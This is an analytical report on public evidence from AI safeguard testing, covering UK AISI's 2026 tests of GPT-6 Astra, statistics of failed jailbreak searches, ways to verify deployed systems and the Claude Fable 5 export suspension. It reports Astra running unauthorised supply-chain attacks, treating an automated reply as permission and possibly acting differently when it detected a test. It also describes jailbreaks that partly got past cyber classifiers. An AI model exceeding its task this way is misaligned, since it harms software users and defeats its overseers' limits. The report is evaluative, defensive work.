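GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, so its safeguards matter more than those of any earlier OpenAI model. UK AISI tested it before release and published the results on 28 September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the institute switched off the cyber classifiers and used a simulation to test whether the model would stay within the limits of an assigned task.

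In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that others depend on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that GPT-5.5 went through a smaller set of tests, which makes its zero less informative. The institute then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval.

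The test examined the model's conduct, not the public safeguards, because the classifiers were off and nobody was trying to get prohibited help past them. The 29.2% therefore can't be read as the rate at which customers would see such attacks. The institute noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour, but the test did not measure how often they do. The institute also warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

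Switching off the classifiers was sensible for that purpose. UK AISI had done the same in a July cyber test of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI said this was "to measure underlying capability". Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* noted that the models in the July test were not commercially available in those configurations. Every report of such a test should include this detail.

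UK AISI again disabled the safeguards for another test of Astra, and published the result on 1 December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra took control of the network in every run it completed, with a median time of 42.6 hours. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

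According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections against risky cyber requests. This is a fair objection to reading the result as a measure of the public product, and it applies equally when a company cites a favourable pre-release test. GPT-6.2 Astra's protections had also changed during development. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the model's refusals "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". A safeguard test done before that adjustment could have given a different result from one done after it.

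No government evaluation of Astra's safeguards appears in the safeguards chapter of OpenAI's system card for Astra or among the titles of UK AISI's posts up to 26 October. The chapter covers OpenAI's automated attacks, four private red-teaming organisations and the non-profit SecureBio, whereas the GPT-5.6 card gave UK AISI's safeguard testing its own heading. UK AISI's posts do include the September test of Astra's conduct. The institute may also have tested Astra's safeguards and kept the result private, as it did with most of its work before 2026.

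OpenAI replayed old jailbreaks against Astra and found no material loss of resistance. None of the cyber jailbreaks from earlier reports led to a qualifying exploit on its benchmark. These jailbreaks may include the ones UK AISI found in July, though OpenAI does not name their sources. If so, the result is good evidence about those old attacks, but no public test has checked the institute's forecast about similar new ones.

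### Evidence that would connect a test to a product

A version identifier is a label that changes whenever the system does. It would have to cover the model, the classifiers and their thresholds, the policy that the monitor applies, and the rules for banning accounts. Each interface and type of account would need its own identifier. The identifier could be an arbitrary number, which would not help attackers. If OpenAI and UK AISI had both published one in April 2026, readers could have checked whether "the version provided" was the version on sale.

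A dated change log would show how the safeguards changed after the test. The Astra card already logs changes to the card itself, with six entries between 9 and 29 September 2026. An entry in a similar log for the safeguards might read "biological classifier replaced, not yet retested". Companies could object that attackers would learn when a defence had weakened, and that thresholds may change too often to list. They could address the first objection by publishing entries some weeks late, and the second by listing only changes above an agreed size. Someone would then have to define that size and check that the company applied it.

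Published retest results would show whether a repair worked. OpenAI gave a good example with an attack it found itself. On CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it when nothing blocked the answers, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after further repairs. OpenAI published these results without revealing how the attack works. If the same four numbers were published for each of UK AISI's jailbreaks, with the version label and the name of whoever ran the retest, outsiders could answer most of the questions that the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards leave open.

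Evaluators could also check the live product. OpenAI reported that CAISI did this in 2025, when it attacked the released ChatGPT Agent and found two flaws. For safeguards against misuse, an evaluator could open ordinary accounts at unannounced times and replay a private collection of old jailbreaks. The company would have to agree in advance not to treat this as a breach of its terms. It should not know which accounts are involved, since it could give them a stricter system. If the company bans an account midway, the evaluator can report how many attempts that took, which would be evidence about the company's monitoring.

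### Proving which system is running

Labels and logs depend on the company's honesty and record-keeping. Techniques from computer security could reduce that dependence, but each covers only part of a safeguard system.

The simplest way to check that a model's files have not changed since a test is to use a cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one of a model's billions of weights gives a different hash, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches. A company could publish the hashes of the model and classifiers on the day of a test, and anyone with access to the files could later confirm that they were the same. The hashes do not show which files the servers are using, and an evaluator who reaches the system only through an interface has to take the company's word that the hashes belong to that system.

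Remote attestation is a way to check what software the servers are running. Some processors can calculate a hash of the software they have loaded and sign it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An evaluator or customer could compare the signed hash with the one from the government test. They would have to trust the chip's maker and the chip's resistance to tampering. The attestation would also have to cover the classifiers and the software that routes requests, because otherwise the company could attest one server and send the public's requests to another. If the company updated a classifier every week, the comparison would have to be repeated every week. Attestation can't cover human reviewers or their decisions about accounts, because it only checks software.

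With a zero-knowledge proof, the company would prove mathematically that a particular answer came from a model with a published hash, without disclosing the weights. This removes the need to trust the chip, but producing such a proof has taken far more computing than producing the answer. For a large model, a company might at best produce proofs for a random sample of answers. The proof also covers only the calculation it describes, so it provides no evidence about the classifiers if that calculation leaves them out.

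Outsiders can check for changes without the company's cooperation by sending the product a fixed set of requests at regular intervals and comparing the answers. If an update alters the answers to 1% of requests of that kind, a set of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered answer (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). If it alters one in a thousand, the set needs about 3,000. In practice the number is higher, because chatbots vary their answers at random and the observer has to distinguish a real change from that variation. A detected change would not show which layer had changed or whether the change mattered. The classifiers are especially hard to test this way, because harmless requests rarely set them off and someone who sends 3,000 harmful ones is likely to lose the account before finishing.

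## What it shows when testers find no universal jailbreak

Companies sometimes report that skilled people searched for a universal jailbreak and did not find one. One may well exist anyway, since by December 2025 UK AISI had found one in every system whose safeguards it had tested. A failed search is better evidence about how hard a jailbreak is to find than about whether one exists, and elementary probability gives a rough estimate of how strong that evidence is.

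### A thousand hours without a find

If testers discover universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that they find none in T hours is e^(−λT). If λ were large, a long search would almost certainly have found one, so a failed search rules out large values. Statisticians conventionally rule out a value if it would have given the observed result less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/T.

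If testers spend 1,000 hours (about six months of full-time work for one person) without finding a universal jailbreak, the upper bound on the discovery rate is 0.003 per hour, or one every 333 hours on average. At that rate, an equally skilled attacker who worked for another 200 hours, or five weeks, would have a 45% chance of success (1 − e^(−0.6)). This is the worst case still compatible with the test, and the true chance may be much lower. Someone who began by treating all rates as equally likely would now put it at about 17% (200/1,200). To bring the worst case below 5%, the testers would have had to search for about 11,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

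Attackers can also outnumber testers. If the true rate is one discovery per 10,000 hours, a 1,000-hour test has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. But if 2,000 equally skilled people each spend five hours on the released product, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, and that person can publish the method. Most people are less skilled than professional red-teamers, so the real chance would be lower, but the formula cannot be used to estimate how much lower because it treats all hours as equal.

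### Why the hours need a breakdown

An hour of failed attempts by a specialist who has broken similar systems is stronger evidence than an hour of failed attempts by a beginner. Suppose the specialist is 20 times as likely to succeed in any given hour. A thousand beginner hours then equal 50 specialist hours, and the upper bound on the specialist's success rate is 0.06 per hour. A specialist who spends 20 hours could have up to a 70% chance of success. The factor of 20 is invented. UK AISI expects that a novice would need "far longer" than its own experts, but gives no ratio.

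Testing done before the last repair is also weaker evidence about the final system. Suppose testers work for 1,000 hours and find jailbreaks after 300, 700 and 900 hours, and the company repairs each one. Only the last 100 hours tested the system that goes on sale. Based on those hours alone, the upper bound on the rate of finding jailbreaks is 0.03 per hour. At that rate, testers would almost certainly find another one in a further 200 hours. The company could still truthfully say that it had tested for 1,000 hours and fixed every jailbreak found.

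The rate also changes as testers learn. Newcomers spend their first days finding out how the safeguards respond, so five people working 200 hours each will probably get further than 200 people working five hours each. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sustained work with the two institutes let testers uncover more complex vulnerabilities than single evaluations would. OpenAI uses some of the same private red-teamers for successive launches so that they can build on what they learned.

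A failed search for a universal jailbreak becomes weaker evidence as attackers learn better methods. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his red-teaming at UK AISI, Davies (2025) said that his team had come up with more sophisticated attacks each time defenders had made progress. Most testers who finished before February 2026 did not have the automated technique that UK AISI announced that month, so their failure is weak evidence that an attacker who has it would also fail.

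Extra hours don't help with a blind spot that all the testers share. If they learned from the same papers and use the same tools, their later work may largely repeat their earlier work. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the system has a kind of weakness nobody on the team would think to test for. If the same team worked ten times as long, the chance would still be 20%, but testing by a second team with a different background might reduce it. In November 2026 UK AISI published a case study of a related problem, in which the choice of attacks made tests of monitors misleading.

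OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 shows that many hours of automated testing can establish little about how well safeguards will withstand human testers. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU hours, roughly what 1,000 data-centre processors can do in a month. OpenAI used the jailbreaks it found to strengthen the safeguards, but UK AISI's testers still broke the safeguards in every round. OpenAI doesn't say how the two efforts overlapped in time, so the human testers may have had some of their successes before the automated search finished.

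For these reasons, a reader can't put a claim of "thousands of hours" of testing into the formula. Two thousand hours could be five specialists working for ten weeks on the final version, 2,000 contest entrants trying for an hour each, or a program running on one processor for twelve weeks. A reader who sets T to 2,000 gets a worst case of 26% for an attacker with 200 hours. If only 200 of those hours were specialist work on the final version, the worst case is 95%. The company should also report its own staff's hours separately from outsiders' hours, because employees know the system better but have more reason to want a good result. Anthropic used both groups to test Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

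### When safeguards block 99% of attempts

Companies also publish the share of harmful attempts that their safeguards block. If that share is 99% and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 63% (1 − 0.99^100). At 99.9%, the chance falls to about 10%. The attacker then needs about 1,000 attempts to reach 63%, which is not many if software sends them.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Someone who keeps resending a request that the classifier detects will probably fail every time, so 100 attempts may give far less than a 63% chance of success. Correlation can also help the attacker. The 99% might be an average over 100 different attacks, of which 99 never work and one always does. An attacker who tries them all will find the one that works and can then use it for every later request. If each attempt instead had its own 1% chance, every further answer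 would take about another 100 attempts. The average block rate can therefore be high even when a universal jailbreak exists.

The rates that companies publish don't fit the formula well either. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests. The remaining 8.5% isn't an attacker's chance of success per attempt, because the requests come from OpenAI's own collection of attacks and model refusals are only one layer of the safeguards. Using it in the formula anyway would give a 59% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that its monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases, on a deliberately hard set of cases. These numbers are useful for comparing models or subjects, but not for working out an attacker's chances. The GPT-5.6 card also has more informative results, which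 show how well the model alone holds up as the attacker's budget grows. OpenAI calls these results "directional rather than definitive", partly because at high budgets the grader as well as the model has to withstand every attack.

If the company bans an account after ten attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 9.6% chance of success with that account. Someone who can open ten accounts gets 100 attempts and a 63% chance, so the value of a ban depends on how hard it is to get a new account. Outsiders can't do this calculation for OpenAI, because it says only that its enforcement thresholds vary between products and will keep changing. Its response to a suspicious account also ranges from extra monitoring to a ban. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can label each end user's traffic so that OpenAI can act against that person alone. If a business doesn't do this, OpenAI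 has a harder time singling out a misuser.

Answers that get past the safeguards may also be harmless. If only one in twenty of them is accurate and useful to an attacker, the chance of getting at least one useful answer from 100 attempts falls from 63% to about 5%. In its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic gives great weight to how much a jailbreak's output helps attackers. A jailbreak that takes them no further than their existing tools gets the lowest rating, however easy it is to use. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell. It would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would add nothing today because every scanner detects it.

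This is a sensible way to rank jailbreaks, but it also lets a company discount one after the fact. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher publicised what he said were dangerous outputs from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic may well be right, but outsiders can only take its word for it unless an independent expert has seen the outputs.

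### Success criteria and access

What a finding of no universal jailbreak shows depends on what the testers count as one. OpenAI's private testers apply a fairly low standard at first, requiring only that an attack produce prohibited output on several examples, and OpenAI then tries the attack on longer tasks. Davies uses the term for attacks that let someone carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. A team that finds nothing by Davies's standard may have found many attacks that meet OpenAI's initial one. A stricter criterion makes a failed search less reassuring, because the result leaves out a larger number of attacks that are dangerous but fall just short of the criterion.

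Testers can fail to find a universal jailbreak even when many ordinary ones work. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Claude Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall was writing for 0DIN, a security organisation whose business is jailbreaks and which therefore has an interest in showing that they are common. Even if the count is right, it contradicts a claim that there was no universal jailbreak only if one of the 11 worked on enough different requests to qualify as universal.

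Giving testers inside information makes a jailbreak they find less alarming and a failure to find one more reassuring. Such information speeds up the search, as Anthropic noticed when it let the government testers see its classifiers' scores. If it makes a discovery five times as likely per hour, a team that has it and finds nothing in 1,000 hours has done the equivalent of 5,000 hours without it. An outside attacker with 200 hours would then have at most an 11% chance of success, compared with 45% if the team had lacked the information. If the team succeeds after six hours, the attacker might need about 30. Nobody has published the actual speedup, which presumably differs from one system to another.

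Switching off account bans has a similar effect. Testers can make thousands of attempts that would have gotten many of a real attacker's accounts banned, and if they still find nothing, the remaining safeguards are probably strong. Testers who use ordinary accounts with bans on may fail because they lose their accounts early. That would suggest the monitoring works, but it would show little about how strong the classifiers are or whether the safeguards would stop a criminal with a supply of fresh accounts.

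More access can also narrow testers' search. Anthropic's documentation helped the government testers concentrate on promising areas instead of "searching blindly for weaknesses". But testers guided by a company's view of its weak points may spend less time on those it has overlooked. A company could guard against this by giving one team full access and another only an ordinary account.

### The 40-fold difference

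UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains the best-known public figures on the effort needed to break safeguards. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the report's aim was to "cut through hype and misinformation". The table gives four comparisons of how long UK AISI's experts took to develop a universal jailbreak.

| What UK AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
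|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes (older system) | More than 7 hours (newer system) |
| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, two categories of request | 10 minutes (non-biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Open-weight and closed models | 20 minutes (open-weight) | 5 hours (closed) |

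The main result, in the top row, is a roughly 40-fold difference in the time UK AISI measured for an expert to find a single attack that made the system comply with most of the harmful biological requests it was supposed to refuse. UK AISI reports that the attack succeeded 98% of the time on the older system and 89% on the newer one. It calls the systems Model A and Model B because it wanted to describe general trends, not compare developers.

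This anonymity limits what the 40-fold figure can show. When the UK government announced the results, it said the time had grown "between model generations" and called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement". That suggests successive models from one company, but UK AISI says only that Model B came out six months after Model A. If different companies made them, part of the difference may be that one company invests more in its safeguards. Differences between companies can be large. In UK AISI's second comparison, two companies' recent models differed at least tenfold on biological requests.

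The ratio is also less precise than it looks. If each time came from a single search and discoveries occur at a constant rate, a 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to about 1,600. But there is other evidence of real progress, since only the newer system required a new jailbreak. Davies called the time taken "a pretty rough metric" that his team hoped to replace, but he also said the change was real progress.

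The comparisons also use different success criteria. For the top row, UK AISI counted how often the system complied, and it warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because the answers could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. In the other three rows, the attack also had to extract information about as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give. The seven-hour and five-hour figures therefore can't be compared directly.

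The third comparison may be the most useful to someone reading a company's claim. Experts took about 30 times as long to jailbreak the same model for biological requests as for others, because companies build some of their defences for particular subjects. A search that covered only biology therefore provides almost no evidence about safeguards against hacking requests. UK AISI found gaps even within a single category, where some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

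Failing to find a universal jailbreak in one model doesn't show that a more capable successor will also resist attacks. In data from a public attack competition, UK AISI found that models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much effort a company puts into them.

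UK AISI has not continued this series in public. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025, and UK AISI's list of posts showed no second edition as of late November 2026. The later public results, such as the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that The Decoder reported, are about hacking, so they can't extend the trend in biological safeguards.

### The minimum a report should state

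A company can make a failed search useful to outsiders without describing any attacks. It has to state how many hours each type of tester worked, listing hours on the final version separately. It also has to state what access the testers had, which categories of request they tried, what counted as success, and what they found, including attacks that fell short of that criterion.

With invented figures, this takes only a few lines:

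Four specialists spent 600 hours and 30 biologists spent 900 hours attacking the launch version, using only biological requests. They could see the classifiers' scores, and account bans were turned off. An attack counted as universal if it drew accurate answers to at least eight of ten test requests. No attack met that standard, and the best one succeeded on five.

A reader could work out from this that a similar specialist with the same access and another 40 hours would have up to an 18% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. They would also know that nobody had tested the safeguards against hacking, and that an existing attack works on half of the biological requests.

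## How a government verdict reached the public in the Claude Fable 5 case

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, three days after releasing it, because the US government had ordered the company to keep the model from foreigners. The order followed a report that researchers had gotten past the model's safeguards. When Anthropic released the model again, it wrote that researchers at CAISI agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

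### The launch on 9 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, to a small number of vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software. Anyone could use Fable 5, but when its classifiers flag a request about hacking, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. A jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give the public the kind of hacking skills that Anthropic had held back since April.

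Anthropic wrote in its launch post that outside organisations had so far failed to find a universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks", meaning long jobs the model works through on its own. It added that UK AISI "has made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window".

In the system card, Anthropic quotes UK AISI's account of that progress. The institute's red-teamers attacked the final launch version of the cyber safeguards, and within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to finish a long one. They were still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model. UK AISI warned that these were interim results and that the time it had needed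 did not show how Fable 5's safeguards compared with others.

Anthropic also cited a bug bounty, a competition that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. In the launch post it said the bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in "over 1,000 hours of testing". According to the system card, participants in the public competition attacked Opus 4.8, protected by safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and not Fable 5 itself. Anthropic counted about 100,000 attempts and estimated that they took "on the order of 1,000 hours", which works out to about 36 seconds each. The participants had no direct programming access, which kept them from heavily automating their attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. A smaller private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful, but Anthropic gives no hours for it.

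Trajectory Labs, a private testing company, provided better evidence for the safeguards. It spent roughly five days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated technique that UK AISI had announced in February, and found no universal jailbreak, though it got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on agentic tasks. Like the public competition, this testing was mostly of the similar safeguards on Opus 4.8.

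### The suspension on 12 June

On Friday 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed the executive order on a voluntary framework for such models, Anthropic received a compulsory order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or making it available to any "foreign person" anywhere; News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the order's main sentence. The order also covered "deemed exports", the legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access. Because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone.

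Lutnick cited laws that allow controls on civilian technology which an adversary's military could use for intelligence. According to News Times, he did not say why the restrictions were necessary.

Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said it understood that the government had learned of a possible jailbreak, and argued that a narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a commercial product. It also said that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams had attacked the safeguards "for thousands of hours in total", and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

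Nobody can estimate an attacker's chances from a combined total like this. It is also well above the hours that Anthropic published three days earlier. The system card lists about 1,000 hours in the public competition, 20 hours by the private tester 10a Labs, about ten days by Trajectory Labs, and between two and three days by UK AISI. If Trajectory Labs and UK AISI each had one person working eight-hour days, the total is about 1,120 hours. To reach even 2,000, nearly 900 more hours must have come from larger teams or from testers whose hours Anthropic didn't give, including its own staff. The American share of the total is unknown, because the card's chapter on these tests doesn't name CAISI or any other US agency, and one outside tester is anonymous.

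The statement also omitted some of the launch post's qualifications. The launch post said on 9 June that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak on long agentic tasks, but the 12 June statement said that no testers had found one at all and didn't mention UK AISI's progress towards one. UK AISI's jailbreak for single questions might count as universal under a looser definition, such as the one OpenAI's private testers apply at first.

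Anthropic also wrote that the tests showed Fable 5's safeguards to be "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model". Some of its evidence points that way. Its automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8, and the anonymous tester ranked Fable 5's safeguards above those of every other model it had tried. But UK AISI had explicitly said that its results did not support such a comparison. Anthropic was answering an emergency order on a Friday evening and couldn't repeat every caveat, but far more people probably read its statement than the caveat on page 66 of the system card.

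### The dispute over the Amazon report

The government explained its concern mostly through officials who spoke to journalists. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*, reports the government's claim that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave it Mythos-level capabilities. CNN, Gold's outlet, learned that the partner was Amazon. Two days after the order, a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's reaction to concerns about the release, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

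iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* also reports a broader worry that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees export controls, told Congress that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). None of these accounts includes technical evidence that an outsider could check.

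Amazon's involvement makes the report harder to dismiss. The company offers Fable 5 to its cloud customers and takes part in Project Glasswing, so it had a commercial reason to want the model to stay available.

On 12 June Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds that in one case Fable 5 had also written code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability.

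Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, anyone who used Amazon's technique to get those results could have gotten them from a weaker model.

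This comparison covers what Amazon's researchers obtained, but the government also had to consider what someone else could obtain with the same technique. The model behind Fable 5's safeguards is much stronger than Opus 4.8. If the technique also worked on difficult vulnerabilities, the easy ones in the report would understate the danger.

Testers could have settled this by trying Amazon's technique on Fable 5 with tasks that Anthropic's strongest models were already known to complete far more often than its weaker ones. In one such test, based on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 without safeguards built a full working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), while Opus 4.8 managed 8.8%. A success rate near 88% for Fable 5 would have supported the government's claim of Mythos-level capabilities, and a rate near zero would have supported Anthropic. Anthropic states that the technique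 exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". It doesn't describe a test of this kind, though CAISI may have run one.

Anthropic also described what the technique unlocked as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" that its classifiers block only as a precaution. That is easier to accept for the vulnerabilities than for the exploit code, because the more detailed rules Anthropic published after the model's return list exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. Defenders write simple exploits to prove that a flaw is real, so the description may still be fair, but an outsider would need to see the code to judge.

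The two sides also disagreed about the standard for a recall. Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so a rule that a single narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases. An official could answer that a narrow gap matters more when the model is unusually good at hacking. Which argument is stronger depends largely on the missing experiment.

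### What the Commerce Department confirmed

Talks began at once, and the Miami Herald, carrying a Reuters report, described meetings between Anthropic's technical staff and officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to what he called "certain trusted partners". In his letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that work on the risks had "yielded significant progress".

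Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. In export control, diversion means a controlled item reaching someone who should not have it. Lutnick's letter cleared Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies with its cyber safeguards lifted, so "appropriate safeguards" probably referred to controls on who could use the model. Citing the phrase as a finding about Fable 5's classifiers would be a mistake.

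Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement on X, in which he again referred to an evaluation of diversion risks and said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Reuters saw his letter to Anthropic and reported the conditions in a story carried by iTnews. The company had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, and Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

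These documents confirm that the government examined Fable 5 and was satisfied enough to let it return. In the passages the press quotes, Lutnick doesn't mention CAISI, describe any attempt to break the safeguards, or call them strong. He may have relied on the new safeguards, on Anthropic's promises, or on both. Fox Business noted that it was not immediately clear what had changed officials' minds.

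Four general web searches found no CAISI report on Fable 5, but none specifically targeted NIST's website, so a report could still exist there. If there is no report, that would fit the halt in CAISI's public reports that Congress asked about in August. On 30 June Anthropic promised government evaluators expanded early access to future models and safeguards, and help from its own technical staff, but it did not promise to publish the evaluators' results.

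### "Extraordinarily strong"

The only first-hand source for CAISI's opinion is therefore one sentence in *Redeploying Fable 5*. Anthropic writes that CAISI researchers tested "both our prior and new safeguards" and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

UK AISI had partly broken the prior safeguards within hours, and Amazon's researchers had gotten around them. If "they" refers to both sets of safeguards, then the CAISI researchers used, or accepted, "extraordinarily strong" to describe safeguards with those known failures. The phrase is defensible if the researchers meant far stronger than any rival's, but a customer who reads it is unlikely to picture a system that an expert team could partly break within hours.

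The researchers' opinion of the prior safeguards also seems hard to reconcile with the order of 12 June, since CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order. The researchers may have tested those safeguards only afterward. Lutnick may also have acted mainly because of Anthropic's conduct or the risk of foreign military use, in which case the strength of the classifiers was not decisive. Or "they" may refer only to the new safeguards. Anthropic gives no dates that would help a reader choose between these explanations.

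Other words in the sentence are also imprecise. "Researchers from" CAISI could mean a few individuals or a team reporting on the centre's behalf. "Agree" implies that someone else, presumably Anthropic, had already expressed the opinion. The sentence doesn't state what "extraordinarily" is relative to.

Just before this sentence, Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the specific technique from the Amazon report "in over 99% of cases". Anthropic doesn't claim that CAISI confirmed this figure, though a reader could easily assume so. It also doesn't say how many attempts the figure is based on. A tester would need at least about 300 attempts to establish it with 95% confidence. Anthropic says that in the few remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Because the figure comes from replaying an old attack, it doesn't show how well the safeguards would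 block a new one.

The new classifier had a cost, which Anthropic disclosed. It blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic wrote in the same post that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 "at the time of writing". By then the public had used the model for only three days. The order had presumably also interrupted UK AISI's work, because its staff would count as foreign persons unless the government made an exception. The post doesn't report whether the attack that UK AISI was still developing on 9 June ever worked.

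The sentence about CAISI is probably broadly true. Anthropic had just spent over two weeks trying to regain the Commerce Department's trust and would have been foolish to invent a verdict from the department's own researchers. Officials had less reason to correct an overly generous summary than an invented one, because the department had just let the model return and a strong endorsement made that decision look sound.

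### How the claim changed in retelling

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported, citing Anthropic, that CAISI researchers had tested the new safeguards and "described them as" extraordinarily strong. The article left out the prior safeguards, and with them the awkward question of why the government had suspended the model. It also changed Anthropic's "agree" to "described", so readers would naturally take "extraordinarily strong" as CAISI's own words. The researchers may have used those words, but Anthropic's sentence doesn't establish that.

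Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models* cited Anthropic as saying that the new safeguards were meant to satisfy the Commerce Department's "requirements". The quoted parts of Lutnick's letters contain no technical requirement, and Anthropic's post doesn't mention one, though the department may well have set some during the talks.

A reader could easily merge two statements into "CAISI approved the safeguards". Lutnick, writing on behalf of his department, used the word "approve" about the model. Anthropic claimed only that CAISI's researchers agreed with a description of the safeguards. Neither Lutnick nor Anthropic announced an official approval of the safeguards, and CAISI's published remit of voluntary agreements and evaluations doesn't include approving products.

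Some changes hurt Anthropic. On 12 June the company had said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were simple and other models could find them without a jailbreak. In Gold's version, Anthropic said the jailbreaks were simple and other models had similar workarounds. This turns a claim that the jailbreak provided nothing new into an admission that everyone's safeguards are easy to get around.

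Launch coverage had varied in the same way. SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public* reported UK AISI's findings in detail, including the institute's warning against comparisons. But CyberScoop wrote that Anthropic did not specify whether testers had found partial jailbreaks, although the system card describes several.

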